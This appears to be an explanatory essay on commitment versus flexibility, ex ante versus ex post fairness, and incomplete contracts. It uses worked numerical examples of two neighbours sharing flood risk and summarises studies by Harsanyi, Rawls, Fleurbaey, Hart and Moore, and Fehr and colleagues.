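Signing early is better only if *G* is more than 20. The pact to pool what the flood leaves was worth 6.25 units to each neighbour, so *G* was 12.5. Signing in September would bring 92.5 and waiting would bring 100, so they should wait. If the flood took 91 of the unlucky neighbour's 100 units instead of 75, *G* would be 24.5, and signing early would be better because it would bring 104.5.

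They can avoid the choice by writing a longer contract. In September they agree to raise the bank if the survey finds that the bank is at fault, to lay the drain if the ground is at fault, and to pool their losses in either case. With the original flood, this contract gives them 112.5 units, more than either of the simpler plans.

So uncertainty forces people to choose between insurance and flexibility only when they can't write enforceable terms for each contingency. The neighbours may not have foreseen that the water could come from a burst main. They may foresee trouble but be unable to describe it precisely enough to put in a contract. Or both may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. In any of these cases, they have to decide how tightly to bind themselves.

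Gaballo and Ordonez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, study a similar trade-off across a whole economy in which people have no insurance contracts. Public information helps people protect themselves by letting them react better to shocks, but it also makes risks harder to trade in the market (the Hirshleifer effect). The paper identifies when the market protects people better than they can protect themselves. In those cases, public information makes society worse off even if it is free and precise. Withholding it doesn't fully solve the problem, because people still take out too little market insurance when each ignores the benefits that reach others through the market.

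In an earlier paper with the same title, Ordonez and Gaballo (2017) found a similar conflict for investors who might need to sell an asset early. Information helps them choose what to invest in but makes the asset less useful as a source of ready cash.

### When the later decision is the worse one

Good's proof assumes that whoever acts on the information will choose what the person who planned to wait would have wanted. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how governments can go wrong even when their goals never change. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain and doesn't want to pay for levees there. But once houses are built, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build. Each decision makes sense at the time, yet the government would have done better with a law against building. A plan is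 *time-inconsistent* if its maker will want to abandon it later even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Temptation produces time inconsistency in a single person. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model someone who will learn how urgently they need money but will also be tempted to overspend. Locking the money away removes the temptation but also keeps the person from meeting a real need. A contract could release the right amount if an outsider could verify the need, but in the model only the person knows how great it is.

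Suppose Ruth has 100 units to divide between this year and next. Her need this year, *θ*, is equally likely to be any number from 0.5 to 1.5. In advance, she values spending *c* now and saving *k* at *θ* log *c* + log *k*. When the time comes, she gives next year only 0.7 of the weight she gave it in advance. Her ideal plan is to spend between 33 and 60 units this year, depending on her need, but if nothing restricts her, she will spend between 42 and 68. The table compares three arrangements by how many of her 100 units she would give up to have the ideal plan instead.

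| Arrangement | What Ruth spends this year | Cost compared with the ideal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full commitment | Always 50 | 1.1 units |
| Full discretion | 42 to 68 | 1.5 units |
| Must save at least 46.4 | 42 to 53.6 | 0.7 units |

The minimum works because a large request is weak evidence of need. Even with the greatest possible need, Ruth's ideal is to spend 60 units, so only temptation can explain her wanting more. The best spending limit is lower, at 53.6, because many people who want slightly less than 60 are also asking for too much. Below the limit, she chooses freely and her spending responds to her need, although she still overspends a little. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger.

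Amador and colleagues prove that when needs are spread evenly, as Ruth's are, no other way of restricting her choices does better. Other distributions can require more complicated rules. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of Amador and colleagues' more general results by showing that the best arrangement may include "money-burning", in which a person has to waste resources to get a certain option. This can happen even when there are only two possible levels of need.

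The same reasoning applies to governments tempted to overspend. A spending cap restricts a treasury in roughly the way a savings account with a withdrawal date restricts Ruth. Halac and Yared point out that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every shock, so it may be best to leave a government some discretion.

### Bad luck and bad reasoning

If Omar's cellar floods and Ruth has to pay him, she may regret signing the pact, but that doesn't show that she chose badly. The pact was worth having in September, when the odds were even, and she would be right to sign it again next year. If people could leave the pact whenever they regretted the outcome, it wouldn't insure anyone.

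Now suppose both neighbours had read records showing that nine floods in ten strike Ruth's side, but assumed the odds were even because a ditch has two sides. Without the pact, Omar's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, for a certainty equivalent of 90.25 units. The pact guarantees him only 62.5, so it was a bad bargain for him even if his own cellar floods and the pact saves him from being left with 25. He could have discovered the mistake in September by thinking harder about the records he had already read.

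People who commit early therefore also give up time to think. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem covers someone who reflects without gathering new evidence, provided that they trust where their reflection will lead. That is, if they knew they would end up 70 per cent sure of something, they would be 70 per cent sure of it now.

A contract could let the parties reopen it if they find an error in their original reasoning, but whoever has lost money will be tempted to call bad luck an error. An outsider who hasn't heard which cellar flooded could check the odds the parties used. It is less clear who could check Omar's claim that he has thought further about what neighbours owe each other and no longer believes in sharing the bill.

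## Is an outcome fair because everyone accepted the risk beforehand?

Suppose Ruth and Omar discuss the flood pact in September but decide to bear their own losses instead. The flood hits Omar's side and leaves him with 25 units and Ruth with 100. Ruth points out that they faced the same odds and both accepted them. Omar replies that his cellar was ruined, and that some of her money would do him more good than it does her. Ruth is judging the arrangement ex ante, by the chances it gave each of them, while Omar is judging it ex post, by how each ended up.

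Either of them could claim to be impartial. A common test of impartiality is the *veil of ignorance*, a real or imagined situation in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. But its two best-known versions support different rules.

### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

The economist John Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-Taking*, imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of a society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the society has *n* members, the observer's expected utility is

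(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

A rational observer therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. If the number of people is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest total utility.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a veil of ignorance that hides more. The people behind it don't know their place in society, their talents or their attitude to risk, and they have no basis for estimating their chances of occupying any particular position. They are also choosing their society's main institutions permanently. Rawls argued that they would guard against the worst position by first securing equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then allowing inequalities of income and wealth only if these brought the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

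The ditch gives an idea of how far apart the two rules are. Suppose Ruth can share her money with Omar after the flood, but lawyers' fees use up some of it, so an equal split leaves each of them with less than 62.5 units. With square-root utility, Harsanyi's observer favours sharing as long as each neighbour keeps more than 56.25 units, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between 100 and 25. Someone who looks only at the worst position favours sharing as long as each keeps more than 25. (Rawls meant his principle for the institutions of a whole society, and would not have applied it to a bargain between neighbours.)

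Harsanyi thought that people with no reason to consider one position more likely than another should treat them all as equally likely. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he added that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls accepted that his rule of guarding against the worst outcome was a poor guide to ordinary choices. He defended it for cases in which people can't estimate the odds, care little about gaining more than they can be sure of, and might otherwise end up in a position they could not accept. The second condition is important because people who care about gaining more have a reason to take some risk for it.

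### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published a second argument in 1955 that does not rely on a veil of ignorance. It concerns an evaluator, such as a government official, who ranks prospects for a whole society. Harsanyi assumed that the evaluator's and each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, and that the evaluator is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone affected is. He proved that such an evaluator must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Economists call this the *aggregation theorem*.

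A coin toss shows why. Heads gives Ruth a utility of 4 and Omar 0, and tails gives Ruth 0 and Omar 4. Each expects 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 2 each, and the evaluator must be indifferent as well. But an evaluator who follows expected utility theory values the toss at the average of its two outcomes. If *W* is the value the evaluator gives to an outcome, then

*W*(2, 2) = ½ *W*(4, 0) + ½ *W*(0, 4)

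The same reasoning applies to every pair of outcomes and every probability, so *W* cannot rate an outcome higher for being more equal. If the evaluator also treats the neighbours alike, (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) are equally good.

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark questioned whether either of Harsanyi's arguments supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. The utilities in both arguments represent people's choices between gambles, and treating them as measures of how well off people are requires a further assumption. If a person's welfare were the square of their utility, adding up utilities would mean adding up square roots of welfare, which favours equality. The theorem also leaves the weights open, so it doesn't determine how a gain for Ruth compares with a gain for Omar.

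*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) concludes that if the numbers do measure welfare and we can compare them between people, anyone who cares about equality must give up one of Harsanyi's other assumptions. They can let the evaluator either depart from expected utility theory or overrule people's unanimous preferences between gambles.

### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond took the first approach in 1967. Suppose the council has one flood barrier, which can protect only one house and is worth 4 to whichever neighbour gets it.

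| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Give the barrier to Ruth** | Ruth 4, Omar 0 | Ruth 4, Omar 0 |
| **Toss a coin for it** | Ruth 4, Omar 0 | Ruth 0, Omar 4 |

An impartial evaluator finds it equally good whether Ruth or Omar gets the barrier. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either of them, so the council may as well give the barrier to Ruth. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Omar a fair chance.

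One reply, from the philosopher John Broome, is that losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Omar from being passed over, and that his utility should reflect the difference. Preferring the toss is then compatible with expected utility theory. But an evaluator who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any set of choices look consistent.

Another worry is that someone who prefers tossing a coin might never stop. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. She tosses a coin and Abby wins. Abby's brother Ben argues that since their mother prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Abby the treat, she should toss again. Their mother replies that he has had his chance. Her answer is consistent only because she takes into account a risk that is already over.

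### A gamble that guarantees inequality

When there is only one barrier or one treat, somebody has to go without, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, consider a case in which an equal outcome is available. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both children would receive it. The safe medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight. The risky one fully preserves one child's sight and leaves the other's severely impaired, and each child is equally likely to be the one who keeps full sight.

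| Medicine | Child | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

A guardian who cared only about Adam, or only about Bill, would choose the risky medicine. According to the principle of *ex ante Pareto*, an option is better if it gives everyone a higher expected utility, so Teresa should choose the risky medicine too. Yet it is certain to leave one child much worse off than the other.

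Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa should choose the safe medicine. They assume that if she knew which child the risky medicine would cure, she would rather have both children at 0.8 than one at 1 and the other at 0.65. She doesn't know which child it would be, but she knows she would prefer the safe medicine in either case. They argue that it would be irrational to choose the option she would reject whatever she learned. The guardians' agreement matters little because it depends on their ignorance, and one of them would change his mind on hearing the facts.

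This argument won't persuade a utilitarian, who would choose the risky medicine even with full information because its total is 1.65 and the safe medicine's is 1.6. It is aimed at people who care about equality once the outcome is known but think that everyone's agreement beforehand settles the matter. They can reply that Teresa should do what is best for each child as far as anyone can tell, and that the safe medicine gives both children a worse prospect for the sake of equality.

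Public health officials face a similar choice. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force judged that routine mammograms could be expected to do each woman in her forties slightly more harm than good. It recommended against them, although Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that screening would have helped some of the women who ended up worst off.

In a variant of the example, the risky medicine cures both children in state 1 and leaves both severely impaired in state 2. Each child's prospects are the same as before, but Teresa can no longer tell which medicine she would choose with full information, because she would want the risky one in state 1 and the safe one in state 2. Since both children will end up equally well off, there is no inequality to weigh against the risky medicine's higher expected utility.

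Fleurbaey proposes a rule that treats the two versions differently. For each possible outcome, the evaluator finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome, and then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. One way to find the level is to take the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low numbers. If only one child is cured, the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.65 is about 0.79 whichever child it is, so the safe medicine is better. If the children share the same fate, the level is 1 when both are cured and 0.65 when neither is, which averages 0.825, so the risky medicine is better.

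The drawback is that the right decision can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect. Suppose only Adam faces the gamble between 1 and 0.65, with a guaranteed 0.8 as the alternative. Under the harmonic mean, he should take the gamble if Bill's welfare is fixed at 0.8 but not if it is fixed at 0.3. By the same logic, decisions about the future could depend on how well off the dead were. To prevent this, Fleurbaey considers requiring an evaluator to approve any gamble that raises the expected utility of a group who will share the same fate, provided that it leaves everyone else's welfare unchanged and free of risk. He proves that this requirement, together with the one about full information, leads back to a weighted sum of utilities, with no concern for equality.

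### Who can complain about a vaccine?

Some moral philosophers avoid adding up different people's gains and losses. According to T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so no number of headaches can outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether people should base their objections to a risky action on the prospects it gave them or on what happened to them.

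In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante answer with an example about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) values a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine then gives each child 8 and the second an expected 9.99. If the government chooses the second, it can tell every family that it did what was best for their child given what it knew.

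About 1,000 children will still die. On the ex post view, each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the government must choose the first vaccine. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that critics see this as a reason to reject the ex post view, which might also rule out flying and building bridges. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later gave it up.

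His original reason for rejecting the ex ante view was that it seems to permit too much. A policy of picking a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, without their consent, might improve everybody's prospects. Rüger adds a case in which a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either kill the one hostage whose box isn't bulletproof or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her on both views. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected welfare is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let the hostage in the weak box die, even though the only difference is that you don't know who it is.

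The experiments and the glass boxes both involve risks that are good for each person on average but that nobody has agreed to take. People who object to the experiments may be objecting to the lack of consent. That explanation fits the glass boxes less well, because the hostages haven't consented to either option.

Several mixed views consider both prospects and outcomes. Suikkanen lets people object after the event and cite the risks they had to live with as well as the harm they suffered. Another approach averages each option's ex ante and ex post scores, but Fleurbaey criticises it for combining the faults of both. He and Voorhoeve have developed a theory that counts inequality in life chances as well as in outcomes. *Egalitarianism about expected utility* objects that this theory runs into the problems of average utilitarianism when the number of people can vary.

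A society can also permit a risky activity and compensate the people it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the society owes them compensation, since on that view they have no complaint about a risk that was worth running.

### Agreements that nobody made

Most of the people in these examples so far have not agreed to anything. Their agreement is a prediction of what they would accept if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract doesn't bind anyone. Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but nobody made an offer, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to buy it at that price on Wednesday.

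Rawls could accept this, because he used the veil to filter out biased reasons, such as Omar's preference for whatever rule suits people with sound walls, and not to show that people had bound themselves. The veil's conclusions are then justified only to the extent that there are good reasons to ignore the information it hides.

Real uncertainty gives people a different kind of reason to accept a rule than imagined uncertainty does. Suppose everybody knows that the risky medicine will cure Adam and leave Bill severely impaired. Harsanyi's observer still expects 0.825 from it, and still chooses it over the safe one. But Bill has no chance of being cured, so by the observer's reasoning he should accept a loss because he might have been Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this use of the veil because it ignores that Adam and Bill are separate people. When nobody knows whom the medicine will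 cure, Bill has his own reason to want it, because it might cure him.

A real agreement also reflects the odds that people start with. Suppose nine floods in ten strike Ruth's side of the ditch, and both neighbours know it. Without a pact, Omar's certainty equivalent is 90.25 units and Ruth's is 30.25. They have 125 units between them whichever side floods, so if a pact guarantees each of them a fixed amount, Omar will sign only if Ruth gets less than 34.75. Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's parties, not knowing which house they would own, would give each neighbour 62.5. The real pact insures both neighbours against the next flood but preserves Omar's advantage of living on the safer side. That may be fair if he paid more for his house because it was safer, but it is harder to defend if they got their houses by lot.

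Ruth's appeal to September is therefore fairly strong if they turned the pact down. The odds were even, Omar knew them, and he could have insured himself. Dworkin later called the result of such a gamble *option luck*, as opposed to *brute luck*, which people have no chance to avoid or insure against. If Omar had never heard of the risk, or if Ruth had refused to sign, she could not say that he had accepted it.

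### What people do when they learn more

In experiments with 702 people, Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people stand by a fair chance once they know more about the outcome. In each task, a computer divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, often unequally, and a subject then divided ten more. The family with the winning ticket received $10.

Suppose the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A. To give the families equal chances, the subject must give the other ten to family B. The subject then learns that the winning ticket is one of those ten, and is unexpectedly allowed to reassign them. Family A's original tickets are now worthless, so splitting the subject's ten evenly would now give each family an equal chance. But a subject who always makes this change gives family A a 75 per cent chance overall, because family A wins half the time with the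 computer's tickets and half of the remaining time with the subject's.

In 44.3 per cent of cases, subjects first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to an even split of their own tickets. They kept to equalising the overall chances in only 17.2 per cent. Practice did not change this pattern.

The switch might be a lapse that people would like to prevent, or they might be following a simple rule, such as "equalise whatever chances are left". To find out, Andreoni and colleagues gave 72 subjects several chances to revise their choices, then offered to let them give up later ones. People who regretted switching should have accepted. Subjects gave up later revisions 40.6 per cent of the time and asked to keep them 30.2 per cent of the time. But those who had made the typical switch at both earlier opportunities gave up later revisions only 17 per cent of the time, compared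 with more than 65 per cent for those who had never revised. Many of those who gave up revisions probably just wanted to avoid entering the same choice twice.

In another test, 46 subjects had to say in advance what they would do if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. People who wanted equal overall chances should have confirmed their original choice, but 57 per cent of the plans were for an even split. Other subjects chose an even split at a similar rate when they received the news. Most people who switched therefore seem to have been following a rule they endorsed, even though it undid the equal chances they had started with.

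Unlike Ruth and Omar, the subjects had nothing to gain or lose. Still, the results suggest that people may support a policy of equal chances and later agree to override it. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of disaster relief, which helps people after a flood but gives them less reason to insure beforehand.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), the people choosing did have a stake. Across five online studies, 2,508 participants harvested trees in what they thought were groups of four, although the other members were bots. Each participant received a field at random, and some fields had far more trees than others. Participants also chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the members with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible. Helping the worst off meant fewer trees in total,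 because the assistant collected more in the rich fields.

Some participants chose before they knew their own field and others chose afterwards. In four of the five studies, those behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off. The exception was a study that replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B". The set-up resembles Harsanyi's veil more than Rawls's, since chance determined the fields, yet most participants behind it chose the principle closer to Rawls's. Their attitudes to risk explained much less of the choice than whether they mentioned fairness in their reasons, and explained little of it overall. But participants had only two options, and earlier experiments found support for a compromise that guarantees a minimum and then aims for a high total.

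After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The answers are especially informative for participants whose first choice had brought them the assistant's help but would no longer do so. The table gives the share of these participants in the second study who kept their choice.

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
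| --- | --- | --- |
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

The veil made people more likely to keep to a principle only if they had chosen to help the worst off, and a third of those people still abandoned it. The comparison with the other group is also less clear than it looks, because participants who already knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst off out of self-interest, which would explain why they changed their minds when they got a rich one. The veil had no clear effect on whether participants kept to their choice in the study where they knew the other members were bots, or in the one with unlabelled principles. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by standing by their principle, whereas Ruth would have to hand over 37.5 units to honour the pact with Omar.

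## How much should a contract fix now and how much leave open?

Ruth and Omar's flood pact fixes what the dry neighbour will pay, so they have nothing to negotiate after the flood. Few larger deals settle everything in advance. A contract is *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in some situation that matters to them. If that situation arises, they have to bargain, and expecting to bargain affects what they do beforehand.

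### Why a partner may invest too little

Suppose Omar can make Ruth a sluice gate next spring. The gate will be worth 20 units to her, but only if she spends the winter building a brick channel that fits no other gate. Making the gate will cost Omar 10 units if steel is cheap and 16 if it is expensive, and the two are equally likely. These numbers come from an example in Hart and Moore's *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004).

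The gate creates a surplus of 10 units if steel is cheap and 4 if it is expensive, an average of 7, so Ruth should build the channel if it costs less than 7. But if the neighbours haven't signed a contract, they won't agree on a price until spring, after she has paid for the bricks. If they split the gain equally, she will pay 15 units for a gate that cost Omar 10, or 18 for one that cost him 16. That leaves her with 5 or 2, an average of 3.5, so she won't build a channel that costs more than 3.5.

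Economists call this problem *hold-up*. Because Ruth has already invested, Omar can get better terms from her. Even if he asks only for an equal split in spring, that split doesn't account for what she spent in winter.

Two simple remedies fail if a court can't check the relevant facts. Omar could pay for part of the channel in advance, but Ruth could keep the money and build nothing. They could set the price equal to Omar's cost, but he could claim that steel was expensive when it was cheap.

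### Ruling some outcomes out

In Hart and Moore's model, a contract is a list of permitted outcomes. The parties commit to considering only those outcomes, but they still have to bargain over which one to choose. Either can refuse to trade, so "no trade" is always on the list and is the disagreement point. They choose among the other outcomes by Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains. Having no contract amounts to permitting every possible outcome.

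Hart and Moore object to letting Ruth pick the price from the list, because Omar could refuse to deliver unless she picked the price he wanted, and a court couldn't tell which of them had blocked the sale.

A *tight* contract has a short list. If it permits only a price of 10 units, Omar will make the gate when steel is cheap and refuse when it is expensive. A *loose* contract has a longer list. If it permits any price from 10 to 16, Omar will always make the gate. The table shows what each contract achieves, before subtracting the cost of the channel.

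| Contract | Price if steel is cheap | Price if steel is dear | Ruth's average gain | Average surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 18 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Loose (10 to 16) | 15 | 16 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Tight (10 only) | 10 | No sale | 5 | 5 |

The loose contract helps Ruth only when steel is dear, by ruling out the price of 18. The tight contract gives her more still, but the neighbours miss a worthwhile sale half the time. Which one they should sign depends on the cost of the channel:

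- If it costs up to 4.5 units, the loose contract is best. Ruth builds the channel and the neighbours never miss a worthwhile sale. (Below 3.5, she would build it even without a contract.)
- If it costs between 4.5 and 5 units, the loose contract no longer covers her investment, so they need the tight one.
- If it costs more than 5 units, she doesn't build it under any contract, although it would be worth building at any cost up to 7.

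In the middle range, the neighbours can do better if the trade consists of many small deliveries. Suppose the channel costs 4.75 units. If they use the tight contract for half the deliveries and the loose one for the rest, Ruth's average gain is exactly 4.75 units. The average surplus is 6 units, compared with 5 if they used the tight contract throughout.

When steel is expensive, the tight contract prevents a sale at 18 units that would benefit both neighbours. But if they could change the price in spring, Omar could also refuse to deliver for 10 when steel was cheap, leaving Ruth no better off than without a contract. The model therefore assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, which Hart and Moore acknowledge is a strong assumption.

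### Which terms to fix

In Hart and Moore's main example, the parties must settle what music to perform as well as the price. An impresario hires a pianist for a concert a year away and must spend money promoting it. By the time of the concert, either Bach or Shostakovich will be the better choice, but nobody knows which when they sign. The better choice is worth 20 units to the impresario and costs the pianist 10 to perform. The other is worth 14 and costs 8. Mozart is a compromise, worth 17 and costing 9 in either case. The table assumes that Bach and Shostakovich are equally likely to be the better choice.

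| Contract | What the pianist plays | Impresario's gain before promotion costs | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The better choice, for 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Any music for 12.5 | The better choice | 7.5 | 10 |
| Mozart for 9 | Mozart | 8 | 8 |

If promotion costs up to 7.5 units, they should fix the fee and leave the music open. If it costs between 7.5 and 8, they have to commit to Mozart for at least some concerts in a series, even though Mozart is never the best choice. If they were 90 per cent sure Bach would be better, "Bach for 10" would be worth 9.4 units to the impresario, more than any contract in the table.

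The pianist and the impresario can leave the choice of music open because their interests partly coincide. The wrong composer leaves the impresario 6 units worse off and the pianist only 2 better off, so with a suitable fee they will agree on the right one. Even listing composers who would never suit the occasion does no harm. But their interests conflict over the fee, since the pianist gains exactly what the impresario pays. If the contract let the fee rise above 12.5, the pianist would bargain for more, and the impresario would have less reason to promote the concert.

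The fee can also be too low. At 10 units, the pianist would earn nothing from performing the better choice and would hold out for music that was easier to prepare. A fee of 12.5 is just high enough to prevent this, and leaves the pianist a gain of 2.5 and the impresario 7.5. A small move towards the wrong composer would raise the pianist's gain and lower the impresario's by the same percentage, so it would not increase the product of their gains.

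Hart and Moore conclude that the parties to a contract should leave a term open only if they are really unsure what it should be. If they already know the range it should fall within, the contract should state that range. This limits flexibility to the terms where it has option value. The parties should also take more care to restrict prices than to restrict what they trade.

### When an open term causes resentment

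Hold-up gives people a reason to fix terms only if somebody has to invest beforehand. In a later theory, Hart and Moore (2008) argue in *Contracts as Reference Points* that leaving terms open can do harm even when nobody does. One of their examples is a wedding. Six months ahead, a family can choose among many caterers, but a week ahead neither the family nor the caterer could easily find someone else. A court can check that the caterer served food, but not how good the cake was or whether the hosts were friendly to the staff.

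The caterer can therefore keep to the letter of the contract (*perfunctory performance*) or to its spirit (*consummate performance*). Hart and Moore assume that the second costs about the same as the first, and that people provide it willingly if they get what they feel entitled to. The contract is the *reference point* for that feeling: each party feels entitled to whichever permitted outcome suits them best, but to nothing better. Anyone who gets less feels aggrieved and responds by *shading*, or holding back on things that no court can enforce. An aggrieved caterer might use cheaper ingredients or refuse to talk through the family's last-minute worries.

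In the model, a party who gets less than they feel entitled to shades, imposing a loss on the other party of *θ* units for each unit of shortfall, where *θ* is more than 0 and at most 1. Suppose Ruth and Omar have signed the loose contract for the sluice gate and steel turns out to be cheap. Ruth feels entitled to a price of 10 and Omar to a price of 16. Whatever price they agree on, their shortfalls add up to 6 units, so shading reduces their combined surplus by 6*θ*. If steel is dear, Omar will deliver only at a price of 16, and neither is disappointed. Shading therefore reduces the average surplus from 7 to 7 − 3*θ*. The tight contract still yields 5, so it is better if *θ* is more than two-thirds, even if Ruth has no channel to build.

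The theory also gives a reason why ordinary employment contracts fix the wage and let the employer choose the tasks. The employer's and worker's interests conflict more sharply over pay than over which task the worker does next.

### Testing whether open terms lead to shading

Hart and Moore had no direct experimental evidence for their assumptions about how people behave. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in a paper also called *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested these assumptions in an experiment with students in Zurich. A full session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, who traded for 15 periods. Each period, a computer put them into new groups of two buyers and two sellers so that nobody could build up a reputation.

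Each buyer wanted one unit of a product and chose between two contracts before anyone knew what the unit would cost to make. The cost was 20 points with 80 per cent probability and 80 points otherwise. The two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction.

- In a *rigid* contract, the auction fixed the price, which was always too low to allow a sale if the cost turned out to be high.
- In a *flexible* contract, the auction fixed only the lowest price. Once the cost was known, the buyer chose any price from there up to 140 that also covered the seller's cost.

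A buyer or seller who couldn't trade received 10 points. In a trade, the seller saw the price and then chose between normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, and low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. Buyers who expected this would always choose the flexible contract, because it allows the same low price when the cost is low and also allows a sale when the cost is high.

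| | Rigid, low cost | Flexible, low cost | Flexible, high cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average price | 40.7 | 51.1 | 98.4 |
| Sellers choosing low quality | 6% | 25% | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 96.8 | 78.9 | 29.7 |
| Seller's average profit | 20.4 | 29.8 | 16.9 |

When the cost was low, sellers chose low quality four times as often under flexible contracts as under rigid ones, even though buyers paid them more. When the price in a flexible contract was close to the minimum, they chose low quality more than 40 per cent of the time. A simple dislike of unequal profits does not easily explain this, because it should have led to more low quality under rigid contracts.

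Over all periods, buyers earned an average of 77.9 points from rigid contracts and 68.9 from flexible ones. They chose each type half the time overall, but the share of rigid contracts rose from 38 per cent in the first period to 56 per cent in the last. About half of the buyers said afterwards that they had not wanted to risk ending up with only 10 points. Fehr and colleagues point out that the ranking of profits depends on the numbers they chose, such as the probability of a high cost.

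Only buyers did better with rigid contracts. Sellers earned 18.1 points on average from rigid contracts and 27.2 from flexible ones, and the two sides together earned about 96 points either way. Rigid contracts led to better quality, but the sales they prevented cancelled out that benefit.

A contract can also be flexible within narrower limits. Fehr and colleagues lowered the highest permitted price from 140 to 95, which was just enough to allow a sale when costs were high. Sellers then chose low quality in 5 per cent of high-cost cases, down from 30 per cent. In low-cost cases the figure fell from 25 to 19 per cent, although buyers were now paying less. Buyers chose the rigid contract only 37 per cent of the time. These results fit Hart and Moore's advice to leave out prices that the parties know they won't need.

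### Who set the terms?

Hart and Moore expected a contract to work as a reference point mainly when people sign it in a competitive market, because they can then see its terms as objective. To test this, Fehr and colleagues replaced the auction with a computer that drew prices at random from the earlier auction results, so prices were just as low but sellers had not competed for them. The share of rigid contracts with low quality rose from 6 to 16 per cent, and buyers chose rigid contracts only 28 per cent of the time.

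The effect was stronger in another version, described by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, in which the buyer saw the computer's price before choosing the type of contract. Sellers chose low quality in 33 per cent of rigid contracts, compared with 25 per cent of flexible ones at low cost. Buyers no longer earned more from rigid contracts (68.8 points, against 71.2 from flexible ones), and by the end of the session they chose them only 9 per cent of the time. A seller can more easily blame a buyer who sees a low price and then locks it in than one whose price came out of an auction.

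Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, doubted that sellers would overlook the buyer's choice of contract even after an auction. They repeated the original experiment at a German university, where sellers chose low quality in 32 per cent of rigid contracts and 33 per cent of flexible ones when costs were low. In a second version, buyers no longer chose the type of contract, and low quality fell to 15 per cent under rigid contracts and 22 per cent under flexible ones.

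Erlei and Reinhold infer that sellers punish buyers for choosing a rigid contract, which is worse for sellers, and think that choosing a flexible one raises sellers' hopes of a generous price. In a questionnaire, sellers said they would want about 20 points above the minimum price to refrain from low quality if the buyer had chosen the flexible contract, but only about 11 if the buyer had not chosen it. Erlei and Reinhold still found that sellers chose low quality less often under rigid contracts at similar prices, so the contract seems to shape what people feel entitled to, though less than in Zurich.

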